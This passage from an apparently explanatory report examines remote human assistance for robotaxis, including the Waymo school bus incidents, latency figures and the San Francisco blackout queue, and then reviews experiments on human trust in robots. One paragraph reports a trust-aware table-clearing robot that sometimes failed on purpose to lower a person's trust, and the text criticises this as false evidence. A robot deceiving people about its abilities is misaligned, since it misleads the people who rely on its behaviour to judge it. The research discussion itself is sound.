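In its report on remote assistance, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked whether the agent had a US driving licence, whether a slow connection had supplied outdated information, and why the car followed the advice. An unclear picture or a careless look by the agent seems a more plausible explanation than the lack of a US licence or a slow connection. The lack of a licence is unlikely because Novi is in the United States and the Waymo agents who hold only foreign licences work in the Philippines. A slow connection is unlikely because the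 typical delay to Waymo's US centres is a fraction of a second, and the stop arms were still out when the car drove off.

It is harder to explain why the car followed the advice. All seven companies that Markey wrote to said that their vehicles would not act on dangerous advice, but his office thinks the Austin case casts doubt on this. The companies' claim is most convincing for suggested routes. In an example from Waymo, the car could check an agent's suggested route against its own sensors, and it waited because it had detected a cyclist about to enter that route.

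When a car asks a factual question because its sensors couldn't settle the matter, it can't check the answer in the same way. The lane past the bus may well have been clear, and a collision check would then have found nothing wrong with driving on. A car can detect a conflict only with what it has recognised, which limits Zoox's statement to Markey that its robotaxis won't act on guidance that "conflicts with reality".

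The car could still combine the answer with its own estimate. Suppose its software puts the chance that the bus's signals are active at 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, and that agents give the wrong answer 2% of the time. After a "No", Bayes' rule gives odds of:

9 × (0.02 / 0.98) ≈ 0.18 to 1

That still leaves a 16% chance that the signals are active, which is far too high for driving past a school bus when the alternative is a short wait. A "No" from a second agent would reduce it to about 0.4% if the two agents' mistakes were independent, but two people looking at the same unclear video may well make the same mistake.

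A wrong "Yes" is also much less harmful than a wrong "No", because it only keeps the car waiting. A company could therefore let its cars act on one "Yes" but require two people to agree on a "No". Joint reliability doesn't reflect this difference, since an unnecessary wait and an illegal pass each count as one failure.

### What investigators have found since

The NTSB's account is preliminary, and the board has not yet determined a probable cause. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, he also notes that the board's recommendations are not binding. By his rough estimate, Waymo's record of school bus violations was perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers.

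In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether Waymo's software update had solved the problem of school bus safety violations. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. Austin's school district had documented 19 violations, and public schools in Atlanta had recorded six.

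Waymo says it has improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and has received no citations since March, according to *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). NHTSA is keeping the total number of incidents confidential and has yet to establish their causes. Waymo needs better questions, video or training if remote agents gave wrong answers in many of the incidents, but better agents would make no difference if the cars drove on without asking them.

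### How much latency matters

*Latency* is the time a signal takes to travel between the vehicle and the remote person. Markey's office collected the following latency figures, in milliseconds (ms), from the companies.

| Company | Typical one-way latency | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, agents in the US | 150 ms | not published |
| Waymo, agents in the Philippines | 250 ms | not published |
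| Nuro | 200 ms | not published |
| Motional | 300 ms from car to agent, 80 ms back | not published |
| Zoox | not published | 333 ms |
| Aurora and Tesla | not published | not published |

Markey's office cites research suggesting that a latency of 300 ms can make remote *driving* dangerous, but says that no research has established a limit for remote *assistance*. It argues that the wide range of figures shows that each company sets its own safety standard.

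For remote assistance, the difference between a delay of 150 ms and one of 250 ms is probably unimportant. At 30 mph, a car travels about 3.4 metres in 250 ms, but about 134 metres in the ten seconds an agent might take to look at the scene and answer. Waymo says the average time from request to answer, including the agent's thinking, is "a matter of seconds". The car has to keep checking the road during that time, and an extra tenth of a second adds little to it.

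Latency matters more if the remote person steers. Tesla lets its operators drive a robotaxi remotely at up to 10 mph. At that speed, a car covers about 2.7 metres while a picture takes 300 ms to reach the operator and a command takes 300 ms to come back. Tesla's latency would therefore be the most useful of all the companies' to know, but Tesla didn't provide it.

Markey's office also argues that pulling over when the connection fails shows that a car relies on remote people. The companies call this behaviour a safety feature, and both descriptions can be true. Pulling over is a sensible default, but it works only if the car can find a safe place to stop without help and not too many other cars are trying to do the same.

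### Operators' mistakes

The joint reliability formula requires knowing how often the helpers are right. The companies have much of the information needed to work this out. Waymo logs every interaction between its agents and cars, and measures whether the agents are correct and how long they take. It says an agent who makes a mistake loses their certification immediately and must retrain. But it doesn't publish how often agents are right. Measuring their speed could also encourage them to answer before they have looked properly.

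There is also no public count of how often bad advice from remote assistants has led to trouble. Motional says remote assistance has not contributed to any crash or near-miss involving its vehicles. Waymo and May Mobility treated this information as confidential.

When a person drives the robot directly, the robot has less chance to catch their mistakes. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, reports that one of the crash reports Tesla filed with NHTSA in 2026 involved a Model Y and was formally classified as a remote-operator collision. A single crash is little evidence of how reliable Tesla's operators are unless we know how often they drive.

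Robot competitions give a more open view of operator error. At the 2015 finals of the DARPA Robotics Challenge, run by the US military's research agency, teams remotely guided robots through a mock disaster site. The robots had to complete tasks such as driving a vehicle, opening a door and turning a valve, and the organisers deliberately made the communications link unreliable. Christopher Atkeson and colleagues, who competed with a humanoid robot, reviewed the event in *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals* (2018). They counted operators' mistakes among the causes of falls, and argued that detecting robot or operator errors early could prevent some falls.

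In tasks like these, small error rates add up because the operator makes so many decisions. If an operator gets each step right 98% of the time and can't correct mistakes, a task with 20 steps succeeds only 0.98²⁰ = 67% of the time. An operator with the same skill who answers one question per task succeeds 98% of the time. A robot that does more steps itself may therefore be more reliable even if it is slightly worse than a person at each one, provided it can recover from its mistakes or ask for help after making them. In practice, operators can correct many of their mistakes, so the real difference is smaller than in this calculation.

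### The San Francisco blackout

A few weeks before the wrong answer in Austin, the main problem in San Francisco was that too many cars needed answers at once. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut off power to 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the electricity company's customers in the city, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxis, that 829 of its vehicles operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m.

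Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but a car sometimes requests confirmation from a human agent that it is safe to go. Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day, but that a surge in these requests created a backlog, which delayed answers and in some cases contributed to congestion.

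Waymo's cars usually work out what to do before an agent answers their requests for help, but at dark traffic signals, according to the company's filing with the commission, they "wait until their requests are addressed". Waiting is normally the cautious choice, because a few seconds' delay at a junction does little harm. But during the blackout, each delayed answer could leave a car standing in traffic.

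*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials, citing Waymo's data, counted nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes. That is about two for every vehicle that operated in the area, although ordinary congestion may have caused some. People had to move more than 60 vehicles manually. Waymo told regulators that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

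The backup for the remote agents was overloaded too. Mary Ellen Carroll, who directs the city's emergency department, said her staff called Waymo's first-responder hotline 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold, The Voice of San Francisco reported. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised and said the surge in requests had also delayed answers on the hotline, according to the SFCTA, the city's transportation authority. The same event therefore made cars more likely to need help, delayed that help, and increased the harm a stationary car could do.

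### Why average staffing isn't enough

Such delays can build up quickly. If each request takes 30 seconds, Waymo's 70 or so agents on duty can answer about 140 a minute. A thousand simultaneous requests would then take about seven minutes to clear, even if no other car needed help, and about 14 minutes if the agents had to spend half their time on other requests.

The queue may not clear while the lights are out, because a car that has received an answer soon reaches another dark junction. Suppose a thousand cars each drive for two minutes between junctions and ask for confirmation at every one. The agents can still answer only 140 a minute, so each car gets an answer about once every seven minutes, after two minutes of driving and five of waiting.

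If the cars instead request help at one junction in five, each car drives for ten minutes between requests, and the fleet makes fewer than 100 requests a minute. The agents can keep up, and the long waits disappear. Without reducing the requests, Waymo would need several times as many agents to get the same result.

These numbers probably overstate how well Waymo's actual system could cope. Spread over 11 hours, 7,000 crossings is about 11 a minute. Even if the cars had asked for help at every one, 70 agents taking 30 seconds per request could easily have kept up. Demand must have been much more concentrated than that, or the agents were much slower, or fewer of them were available. Waymo said in its letter that only agents certified for a type of request can answer it, so some of the 70 may not have been able to help.

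Connections may also have been a problem. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the blackout knocked out cellular networks as well as traffic signals. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, suggests two other possible causes, which he labels as speculation. The cars may have rejected the agents' advice, or the company may have been poor at sorting and assigning requests.

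Smith also noticed that some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking others. If cars are stuck in a line, the fourth can't move until the three in front do, so answering its request first achieves nothing. A system that answers requests in order of arrival could waste much of its capacity on cars that are still blocked. Dispatchers would need to treat the cars as a group and free the one at the front first.

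A company can easily miss this risk if it plans staffing around averages. Suppose each car in a fleet of 1,000 needs help 2% of the time, independently of the others. On average, 20 cars need help at once, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) ≈ 4.4, so 35 agents would almost always be enough. Then suppose a blackout causes half the fleet to need help at once for 11 hours in one year. The average for the year rises only from 20 to 20.6, but during the blackout 35 agents have to help 500 cars.

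When cars request help independently, a larger fleet is easier to support because the random ups and downs in requests partly cancel out. This doesn't happen in a blackout, when all the cars need help for the same reason, so a larger fleet is harder to support. A company whose ratio of agents to cars has worked well for years may therefore have learned very little about how it will work in an earthquake.

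### What Waymo changed

Waymo stopped its service in the area that evening, told its cars to pull over and returned them to their depots in waves. Koopman told Fortune that it should have done so as soon as the cars started having trouble. He called the event an "operational management failure" rather than an apparent software failure. Stopping earlier would have kept more cars out of the queue, but the distinction between management and software isn't so clear, because the cars' software requested confirmation and then waited, and Waymo decided to change it.

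The company said it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution early in its deployment and would now adjust them to the size of its fleet. It began sending its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". It also promised to improve its emergency procedures and update its training for first responders. At the March hearing, the company and city officials agreed it relied too much on first responders to remove disabled vehicles.

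Smith had argued before the blackout that a car may not belong in level 4 if it pauses in a traffic lane to wait for help in a way that a human driver wouldn't. Level 4 is the industry's category for vehicles that can reach a safe state without a person taking over. Asking for help less often makes such pauses rarer, but it doesn't give the car a better place to wait when it does need help.

It makes sense for cars to ask for help less often during a blackout if answers would arrive late, because even a very accurate helper then adds little. But asking less also removes a check at junctions where human drivers may be confused about whose turn it is. Waymo hasn't published how often its agents told a car not to go. If they approved nearly every request, the checks prevented few mistakes and caused a lot of waiting. If they often refused, the cars will need to be much better than before at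 judging dark junctions by themselves.

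## How does autonomy affect trust?

When a robot asks for help less often, the people responsible for it have to decide for themselves when to check on it. That decision depends partly on how much they trust the robot. Greater autonomy might increase their trust, and it might also make their trust match the robot's actual reliability more or less closely.

### Measuring trust

Most researchers measure trust by asking people to rate the robot. A common questionnaire, the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT), separates *capacity trust*, which covers whether the robot seems reliable and capable, from *moral trust*, which covers whether it seems sincere and ethical. Other researchers infer trust from behaviour, such as how soon people take over, whether they follow the robot's advice, or whether they would bet money on it. Ratings and behaviour can differ, since an operator who doubts a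 robot may still be too busy to take over from it.

Neither kind of measure shows whether trust is calibrated unless the researcher also knows how reliable the robot is in each situation. Suppose a delivery robot succeeds at 99% of quiet crossings and 79% of busy ones, and four fifths of its crossings are quiet. A supervisor who expects it to succeed 95% of the time everywhere is right on average, but trusts it slightly too little at quiet crossings and far too much at busy ones. A questionnaire about the robot as a whole would not detect either error.

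In *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Robot Reliability Changes* (2024), a virtual-reality experiment, participants judged a simulated robot's reliability before they had seen enough evidence. Confirming that a robot is very reliable can take a lot of evidence. A robot that fails at 1% of crossings has about a 5% chance of completing 300 in a row without a failure (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A supervisor therefore needs to see about 300 successes in a row to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to be equally confident that it is below 0.1%. Most passengers and customers will never see that many, so their trust in a very reliable robot has to come from its reputation, published figures or guesswork.

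### Sharing control with an accurate robot

In *Effects of Shared Control on Cognitive Load and Trust in Teleoperated Trajectory Tracking*, Pan, Eden and colleagues (2024) varied how much a robot contributed to a movement and measured trust and workload. Twenty-four people aged 18 to 32 steered a robot arm in the next room, using a hand controller and a picture on a screen. They had to follow a point along a wavy path for ten seconds at a time while tapping a memorised rhythm on a keyboard. An eye tracker recorded their pupils.

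The software blended the two sets of commands:

u = γu_r + (1 − γ)u_h

Here u_h is the position the person commanded, u_r is the correct position on the path, and γ is the robot's share of control. Every participant worked with γ at 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8, and half started with the two higher values. The researchers did not tell participants which value was in use. They compared 0.8 with 0.2 and treated the rounds at 0 and 0.6 as time to get used to low or high autonomy.

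| Measure | Change from γ = 0.2 to γ = 0.8 | F(1, 22) | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking error | Fell from 2.16 cm to 0.83 cm | 129.0 | < 0.001 |
| Trust (MDMT, capacity only) | Rose | 41.4 | < 0.001 |
| Rated workload (NASA-TLX) | Fell | 46.6 | < 0.001 |
| Rhythm error, short intervals | No clear change (7.5% to 5.5%) | 1.1 | 0.30 |
| Rhythm error, long intervals | No clear change (8.1% to 6.8%) | 0.9 | 0.36 |
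| Pupil measure of workload | No clear change | 0.1 | 0.77 |

People trusted the robot more when they had less control over it. Answers to a single question, "How much do you trust the robot?", correlated strongly with scores on the longer questionnaire (r = 0.87), so the single question is useful for measuring trust often.

However, the robot's own commands were always correct, so the high trust ratings were justified. The experiment couldn't show whether people would also trust an autonomous robot that made mistakes. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings may reflect comfort with better performance rather than greater trust. The same may be true of the workload ratings, which fell even though the rhythm and pupil measurements showed no drop in workload.

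The tracking errors suggest that people also relied on the robot in a way the questionnaires didn't measure. Since the robot's commands were correct, the error in the blended command was the person's error multiplied by 1 − γ. The 2.16 cm error at γ = 0.2 therefore implies that the person's commands were off by about 2.7 cm (2.16 / 0.8), while the 0.83 cm error at γ = 0.8 implies that they were off by about 4.2 cm (0.83 / 0.2). People may have steered less carefully when the robot had more control, although a lag in the arm's movements could explain part of the difference.

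The researchers also expected the link between workload and trust to depend on the level of autonomy. With high autonomy, people who reported more workload seemed to trust the robot less, while with low autonomy trust was about the same whatever the workload. The difference between these patterns was not significant (t = −0.96, p = 0.34), and the researchers concluded that workload and autonomy appear to affect trust independently. That conclusion is stronger than the data support, because a study of 24 people could easily miss such a difference.

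Trust was also lower when tracking errors were larger (r = −0.56), but this correlation pools the high- and low-autonomy rounds. Higher autonomy reduced errors and raised trust, so errors and trust would be correlated even if people ignored how well they were doing within a round.

### How far performance drives trust

*A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Human-Robot Trust* by Hancock, Billings and colleagues (2011) is the best-known attempt to estimate what affects trust in robots. They started with 168 articles and could use about 19. Some reported correlations with trust, while others compared trust between groups, which gives a difference in standard deviations (d).

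| What varied | Average correlation with trust (95% interval) | Studies | Average d | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot's performance | 0.34 (0.25 to 0.43) | 5 | 0.71 | 2 |
| Its other attributes, such as appearance | 0.03 (−0.09 to 0.15) | 5 | 0.47 | 8 |
| The task and team | 0.11 (0.02 to 0.20) | 4 | 0.47 | 5 |
| The person | 0.09 (0.00 to 0.19) | 7 | −0.02 | 2 |

Performance has the strongest link with trust, but a correlation of 0.34 accounts for only about 12% of the variation in trust (0.34² ≈ 0.12). Results also varied between studies much more than chance would explain, so the link may be far stronger in some settings than in others. The experimental figure of 0.71 comes from just two studies.

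Hancock and colleagues counted the level of automation as one kind of performance, along with reliability, predictability and rates of failure and false alarms, so their results give no separate estimate for autonomy. A more autonomous robot may be trusted more because it does the job better, as in the tracking experiment, but the meta-analysis can't show what happens to trust when autonomy increases but performance doesn't.

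*A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (2016) updated the earlier work and covered all kinds of automation. Machine factors had an average correlation of 0.41 with trust, compared with 0.24 for all robot factors in 2011. Human factors had a correlation of only 0.16, but in experiments their average effect was 0.49 standard deviations, almost as large as the 0.53 for machine factors. The earlier figure of about zero for human factors probably reflected a shortage of studies more than a lack of effect.

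### Robots whose reliability changes

An average also doesn't show how trust changes while someone is using a robot. In *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012) studied this by having people take a real robot through a slalom course. Participants could leave the robot fully autonomous or switch to a mode in which they shared control. A second task kept them so busy that they needed the autonomous mode to finish in time. The robot's reliability dropped early in some runs, in the middle of others, and late in others. After each wrong turn, a recorded voice announced the number of mistakes so far and the penalty.

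The drops affected people's trust, how often and when they switched modes, and how well they thought they had done. Trust was more strongly linked to people's own actions than to the robot's performance. This fits the modest correlation in the meta-analysis, since people who are partly in control may not separate their own results from the robot's.

In *Potential Measures for Detecting Trust Changes*, Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues (2012) counted 181 mode switches in runs where the robot's reliability dropped in the middle, 125 where it dropped early and 94 where it dropped late. Only 39 of these 400 switches followed a warning, so people mostly acted on what they saw or on their own plans.

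The effect of timing on reaction speed is less clear. Across all switches, people took twice as long to leave the autonomous mode when the drop came in the middle of a run as when it came early. But among the few switches that followed a warning, people reacted most slowly when the drop came early. Kaniarasu and colleagues suggest that people need longer to recognise a problem when they have just started using the robot.

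In the same analysis, people's trust ratings didn't match their behaviour. Those who received more warnings before they switched gave the robot lower trust ratings (r = −0.40) but used its autonomous mode more (r = 0.42). The researchers suggest that people couldn't tell the robot's failures from their own and so chose the easier way of driving. A simpler explanation may be that people who stay in autonomous mode longer give the robot more chances to take a wrong turn, and so hear more warnings.

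A follow-up experiment, *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*, measured trust during the run as well as afterwards. Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013) found that early drops in reliability reduced trust at the time, but questionnaires at the end did not show this loss. A company that surveys its operators after a shift could therefore miss distrust that led them to take over from the robot all morning. Trust also lagged behind changes in the robot. Displaying the robot's confidence changed which mode people used, independently of trust.

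People may also regain trust in a robot more slowly than they lose it. According to Chiou and colleagues' summary of the 2012 experiment, people waited longer to return to autonomous mode after reliability improved than they had waited to leave it.

The project's final report, published on Grantome, adds that failures reduced trust immediately and that feedback about the robot's status could raise trust but gave operators more work. It also states that people trusted the robot more when they had less situation awareness. This is worrying because high degrees of automation can reduce awareness, so people could trust the robot more as they lose the information they would need to notice a failure.

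Trust can also recover without any improvement in the robot. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) measured people's trust in a construction robot during two tasks. In the first, delivering materials, the average score was 65.3 before anyone had worked with the robot, 76.5 after it succeeded and 57.0 after it failed. The robot then apologised and displayed a sad face, and trust rose to 65.6, recovering 44% of the loss. In the second task, trust fell from 74.2 to 54.1 after a failure, and an apology recovered 38% of the loss. An apology alone gives people no reason to expect fewer failures, so an apologetic robot could end up with more trust than its reliability justifies, although a failure it admits may deserve less distrust than one it doesn't notice.

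### The loop between trust and intervention

Hancock and colleagues point out that the less people trust a robot, the sooner they intervene. Intervening early takes effort and also prevents people from seeing evidence that might change their minds. If an operator takes over before every difficult crossing, nobody finds out whether the robot would have managed it.

An example shows how this can keep distrust going. Suppose that taking over takes an operator one minute, while recovering from a failure takes 50 minutes because somebody has to fetch the robot. Taking over then saves time on average only if the chance of failure is above 1 in 50, or 2%. The robot really fails at 0.5% of crossings, but the operator expects 5%, as if they had seen one failure in 20. Thirty more crossings without a failure would bring their estimate down to one in 50, but they never see those crossings because they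 take over at each one. They keep spending a minute per crossing indefinitely, when they would lose an average of 15 seconds by leaving the robot alone.

Trusting the robot too much tends to correct itself, but only through failures. Suppose the robot fails 5% of the time and the operator expects 0.5%, as if they had seen one failure in 200 crossings, so they leave it alone. After 100 more crossings and about five failures, their estimate reaches 2% and they start taking over. Those failures may be acceptable if each one means fetching the robot, but not if each one is a collision. The operator also has to hear about the failures. In a large fleet, a colleague may deal with them, and if nobody is watching, a near miss doesn't change anyone's estimate.

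High trust also delays the interventions that people do make, which is probably part of why rising trust predicted slower takeovers in one of Griffiths and colleagues' air traffic experiments.

A log of interventions doesn't show which were necessary. A company could replay each one in a simulator to estimate what the robot would have done. Without such a check, better software might seem to make no difference for months because operators kept taking over in the same places.

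Distrust can keep people from using a robot at all. Hancock and colleagues describe an armed robot called SWORD, which the US military deployed to Iraq in 2007. It was fully operational, but soldiers never used it in the field because they didn't trust it to work properly in dangerous situations. They may have been right, but they couldn't judge from its performance in Iraq because they never used it there.

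A robot can earn trust by starting with tasks where mistakes do little harm. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), a robot cleared a table with a human teammate. Its software estimated the person's trust from the interaction, predicted how each of the robot's actions would change that trust, and chose the actions expected to give the team the best results over time. In tests with 201 people in simulation and 20 with a real robot, it learned to start with low-risk objects, which built up trust before it moved on to riskier ones.

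The robot also sometimes failed on purpose, to reduce trust when that would help the team. Deliberate failure might be better than letting someone depend on the robot for a job it can't do, but it gives people false evidence about the robot's abilities. A plain warning that the robot is bad at a certain job would be more honest and easier for people to apply to the right cases.

### Following a robot that has failed

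People sometimes depend on a robot even after watching it fail. Paul Robinette and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology tested this with a mock fire in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016). A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" led each participant to a conference room to fill in a survey. For some participants, it first went into the wrong room and drove in circles. Once the conference room door was closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. Outside the door, the robot pointed towards a back exit, although participants had entered the building through a doorway marked with exit signs.

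All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, including the half who had seen it perform badly a few minutes earlier. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes smaller tests that brought the total number of volunteers to 42. In one, people still followed the robot after an experimenter told them it had broken down. People questioned the robot only when it made obvious mistakes during the emergency. Even then, some followed its directions to a dark room blocked by furniture.

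Only 13 people in the main experiment had seen the robot fail. Even if a fifth of the public would refuse to follow such a robot, 13 randomly chosen people would all follow it about one time in 18 (0.8¹³ ≈ 0.055). Most of the volunteers were college students.

It is also unclear how well the experiment measured trust. Participants may have assumed that a university wouldn't put them in real danger, that the researchers wanted them to follow the robot, or that a robot bad at finding conference rooms could still find the fire exits. The researchers suggest that the robot became an authority figure under time pressure. All of these would lead people to follow the robot, but only some involve believing it was reliable.

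In earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes, according to the Georgia Tech Research Institute. The urgency of the smoke and alarm or the presence of a real robot could explain the difference.

Alan Wagner, one of the researchers, has since moved back towards simulation. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) put people in a simulated building where an animated crowd went one way and a robot pointed another. People were more likely to follow the robot if it explained itself. This extends the original finding to a case where other people contradict the robot, but it doesn't repeat the physical experiment. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) says the earlier work left many factors unexplored and describes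 physical evacuation experiments as daunting, partly because the emergency has to seem real. Virtual reality makes it easier to test more people and more kinds of failure. But since people behaved so differently in the earlier simulations, researchers would still need some physical tests to check the results.

### Who can change the mode

Trust may also depend on whether the person alone decides when the robot takes control. In *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems*, Chiou, McCabe and colleagues (2021) had 20 people guide a simulated robot through a disaster site to find a victim and come back. They could steer with a joypad or click on a destination and let the robot drive there. For ten of them, only the person could switch between these modes. The other ten had mixed-initiative control, in which the robot could switch too if it was making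 poor progress.

Each participant did five trials. In each one, the researchers disturbed the robot's laser sensor for 30 seconds, which made its autonomous driving worse. At another point in the trial, they gave the participant a demanding visual puzzle, which made manual driving worse. After each trial, participants rated their agreement with statements about trust on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | First trial | Fifth trial | p |
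|---|---|---|---|
| **Person or robot can switch** | | | |
| Trust in the robot | 4.60 | 4.90 | 0.034 |
| Trust in oneself | 3.75 | 4.50 | 0.01 |
| Understanding between person and robot | 4.15 | 4.80 | 0.01 |
| **Only the person can switch** | | | |
| Trust in the robot | 4.35 | 4.55 | Not significant |
| Trust in oneself | 4.15 | 4.70 | Not significant |
| Understanding between person and robot | 4.25 | 4.70 | Not significant |

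The ratings only weakly support Chiou and colleagues' suggestion that people got to know the robot better when it took an active part in switching. Trust in the robot rose by 0.3 points in one group and 0.2 in the other. Only one of these rises was significant, but that doesn't show that the two rises differed. Averaged over all five trials, trust in the robot did not differ significantly between the groups (4.71 and 4.39). It was also so close to the maximum of 5 that it had little room to rise.

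The experiment suggests that people don't necessarily resent a robot that can take control from them. Both groups left the robot in autonomous mode more than three quarters of the time. In the mixed-initiative group, people who reported a better understanding with the robot also switched modes less often and finished sooner. That understanding may have led to better teamwork, or a smooth run may have made people feel that they understood the robot.

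### Explaining the robot's advice

Another way to improve calibration is to make a system more *transparent*, which means showing people how it reached its advice. If people can check the reasoning in each case, they have less need to rely on a general impression of the system.

*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 193 people chose between two uncrewed vehicles in 120 simulated missions, with help from a software adviser. The adviser was 90% reliable for half of them and 65% reliable for the others. The medium-transparency version displayed its scores for each vehicle's travel time, fuel use and detectability. The high-transparency version also displayed which hazards it had considered and how much each had changed the score, so a missing hazard symbol could reveal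 a mistake.

The researchers distinguished *disuse* (rejecting good advice) from *misuse* (accepting bad advice). With medium transparency, people used good advice less accurately when the adviser was generally unreliable, a large effect (d = 1.06). With high transparency, the adviser's general reliability no longer made a significant difference. The extra information also cut the average time for a correct decision from 18.0 to 13.5 seconds, and workload from 57.6 to 53.0.

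Transparency did not eliminate misuse. With the high-transparency display, people rejected 76% of wrong recommendations from the unreliable adviser but only 65% from the reliable one. The information they needed was on the screen in both cases. Gegoff and colleagues think people checked it less when the adviser was usually right, although the experiment didn't track where they looked. The difference in rejection rates was modest (d = 0.43), and transparency had no significant overall effect on misuse.

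People rated their trust in the reliable adviser at 3.14 out of 5 and in the unreliable one at 2.30, so trust roughly followed reliability. Transparency had no detectable effect on these ratings, even though it clearly improved how people used the advice. A designer who looked only at the ratings would have wrongly concluded that the extra information was useless. Other experiments have found that transparency does raise trust or keep it steadier, but it matters more whether people accept correct advice and reject wrong advice.

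A display of a robot's reasons can help operators only if they have time to read it. It works best when it makes a mistake obvious at a glance, as a missing hazard symbol might. Someone supervising 20 robots is unlikely to study a chart for each one, especially if the last hundred charts contained no mistakes.

### Personality and sense of control

People differ in how strongly they believe their own actions determine what happens to them, a trait psychologists call *locus of control*. Someone with an internal locus thinks results depend mostly on their own efforts, while someone with an external locus gives more weight to luck or other people.

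In the group of ten where only the person could switch modes, Chiou and colleagues found that people with a more internal locus of control trusted the robot less (ρ = −0.67). They found no significant link in the mixed-initiative group. They suggest that people who feel solely responsible are reluctant to hand over control, and so don't find out how reliable the robot is. This would be the loop of distrust again, starting from personality. But if that explanation were right, locus of control should also be linked to how much people used the autonomous mode, and the study found no significant link. The researchers also tested many correlations on very small groups, and no participant had a strongly external locus of control.

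*Effects of Perceived Robot Autonomy and Personal Differences on Trust in Human-Robot Interactions*, by Fallahi, Holthaus and colleagues (2025), found no significant effect of personality on trust. The 33 participants met Pepper, a humanoid robot, and completed questionnaires on five broad traits, such as extraversion and conscientiousness. People who already had negative attitudes towards robots found Pepper less warm and felt more discomfort around it, but they didn't trust it significantly less. With so few participants, the study could have detected only quite strong links. Personality may matter somewhat, but neither experiment gives a company good reason to select operators by it.

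### When people learn that a human is involved

The Pepper experiment mainly tested whether people trust a robot more if they *believe* it is autonomous. This matters for services whose customers may not know how much remote staff contribute, particularly since robotaxi companies have refused to disclose how often their staff help.

A person controlled the robot Pepper for all 33 participants. The researchers told 16 of them that it was acting independently. They told the other 17 that somebody was controlling it, and showed them the control room. The robot then asked each participant to show an identity document, fill a cat's bowls, solve a Sudoku puzzle and dance.

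| | Told it was autonomous | Told a person controlled it | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showed identity document | 13 of 16 | 12 of 17 | 0.69 |
| Filled the bowl | 13 of 16 | 11 of 17 | 0.44 |
| Played Sudoku | 14 of 16 | 15 of 17 | 1.00 |
| Asked for help with it | 10 of 16 | 13 of 17 | 0.46 |
| Danced | 7 of 16 | 8 of 17 | 1.00 |
| Sincerity rating | 6.36 | 5.16 | 0.04 |
| Capability rating | 5.85 | 5.10 | 0.14 |
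| Reliability rating | 5.62 | 5.13 | 0.35 |
| Ethics rating | 6.01 | 5.88 | 0.94 |

People's beliefs about the robot's autonomy had no clear effect on whether they did as it asked. They rated the robot as more sincere if they thought it was acting by itself, but sincerity was one of four trust ratings, and the difference would not be significant after a standard correction for testing all four.

The groups also differed in more than what they believed. When participants knew about the human controller, that person came to adjust the robot before each task and announced that it was ready. Frequent adjustments could make any robot seem less impressive. This group was also more conscientious on average, which might have made them more willing to follow instructions and so hidden an effect on behaviour.

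Learning about remote staff from a news report after a year of riding in robotaxis would be different from hearing about them at the start. It could affect capacity trust, because the car needs more help than the passenger had assumed, and moral trust, because the company kept quiet about it. The two could move in opposite directions if passengers are glad to have a person available but annoyed that nobody told them. Fallahi and colleagues told all the participants the truth at the end of the session, after the trust questionnaire. Repeating the questionnaire then would have tested how people react when they discover that a human was controlling a robot they thought was autonomous.

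## Should the division of work change over time?

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers kept the same division of work for the whole task. But conditions change while a robot is working. A robot that drives well on an empty pavement may get stuck in a crowd a minute later, and an attentive operator may have to answer the phone. Changing who does what during a task might therefore work better than any fixed arrangement. The division can also change over months, because a robot can learn from the people who correct it.

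### Three ways to switch

Under *human-initiative* control, only the person can change the robot's level of autonomy, for instance by pressing a button to take over the steering or give it back. Under *robot-initiative* control, only the software can change it, and under *mixed-initiative* control, either can. Research on other kinds of automation often uses *adaptable* for systems whose level of autonomy the person changes and *adaptive* for systems that change it themselves.

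A person may know why the robot has stopped, but when overloaded they may not realise that they should hand over control. Software doesn't get distracted, but it can react only to what it measures.

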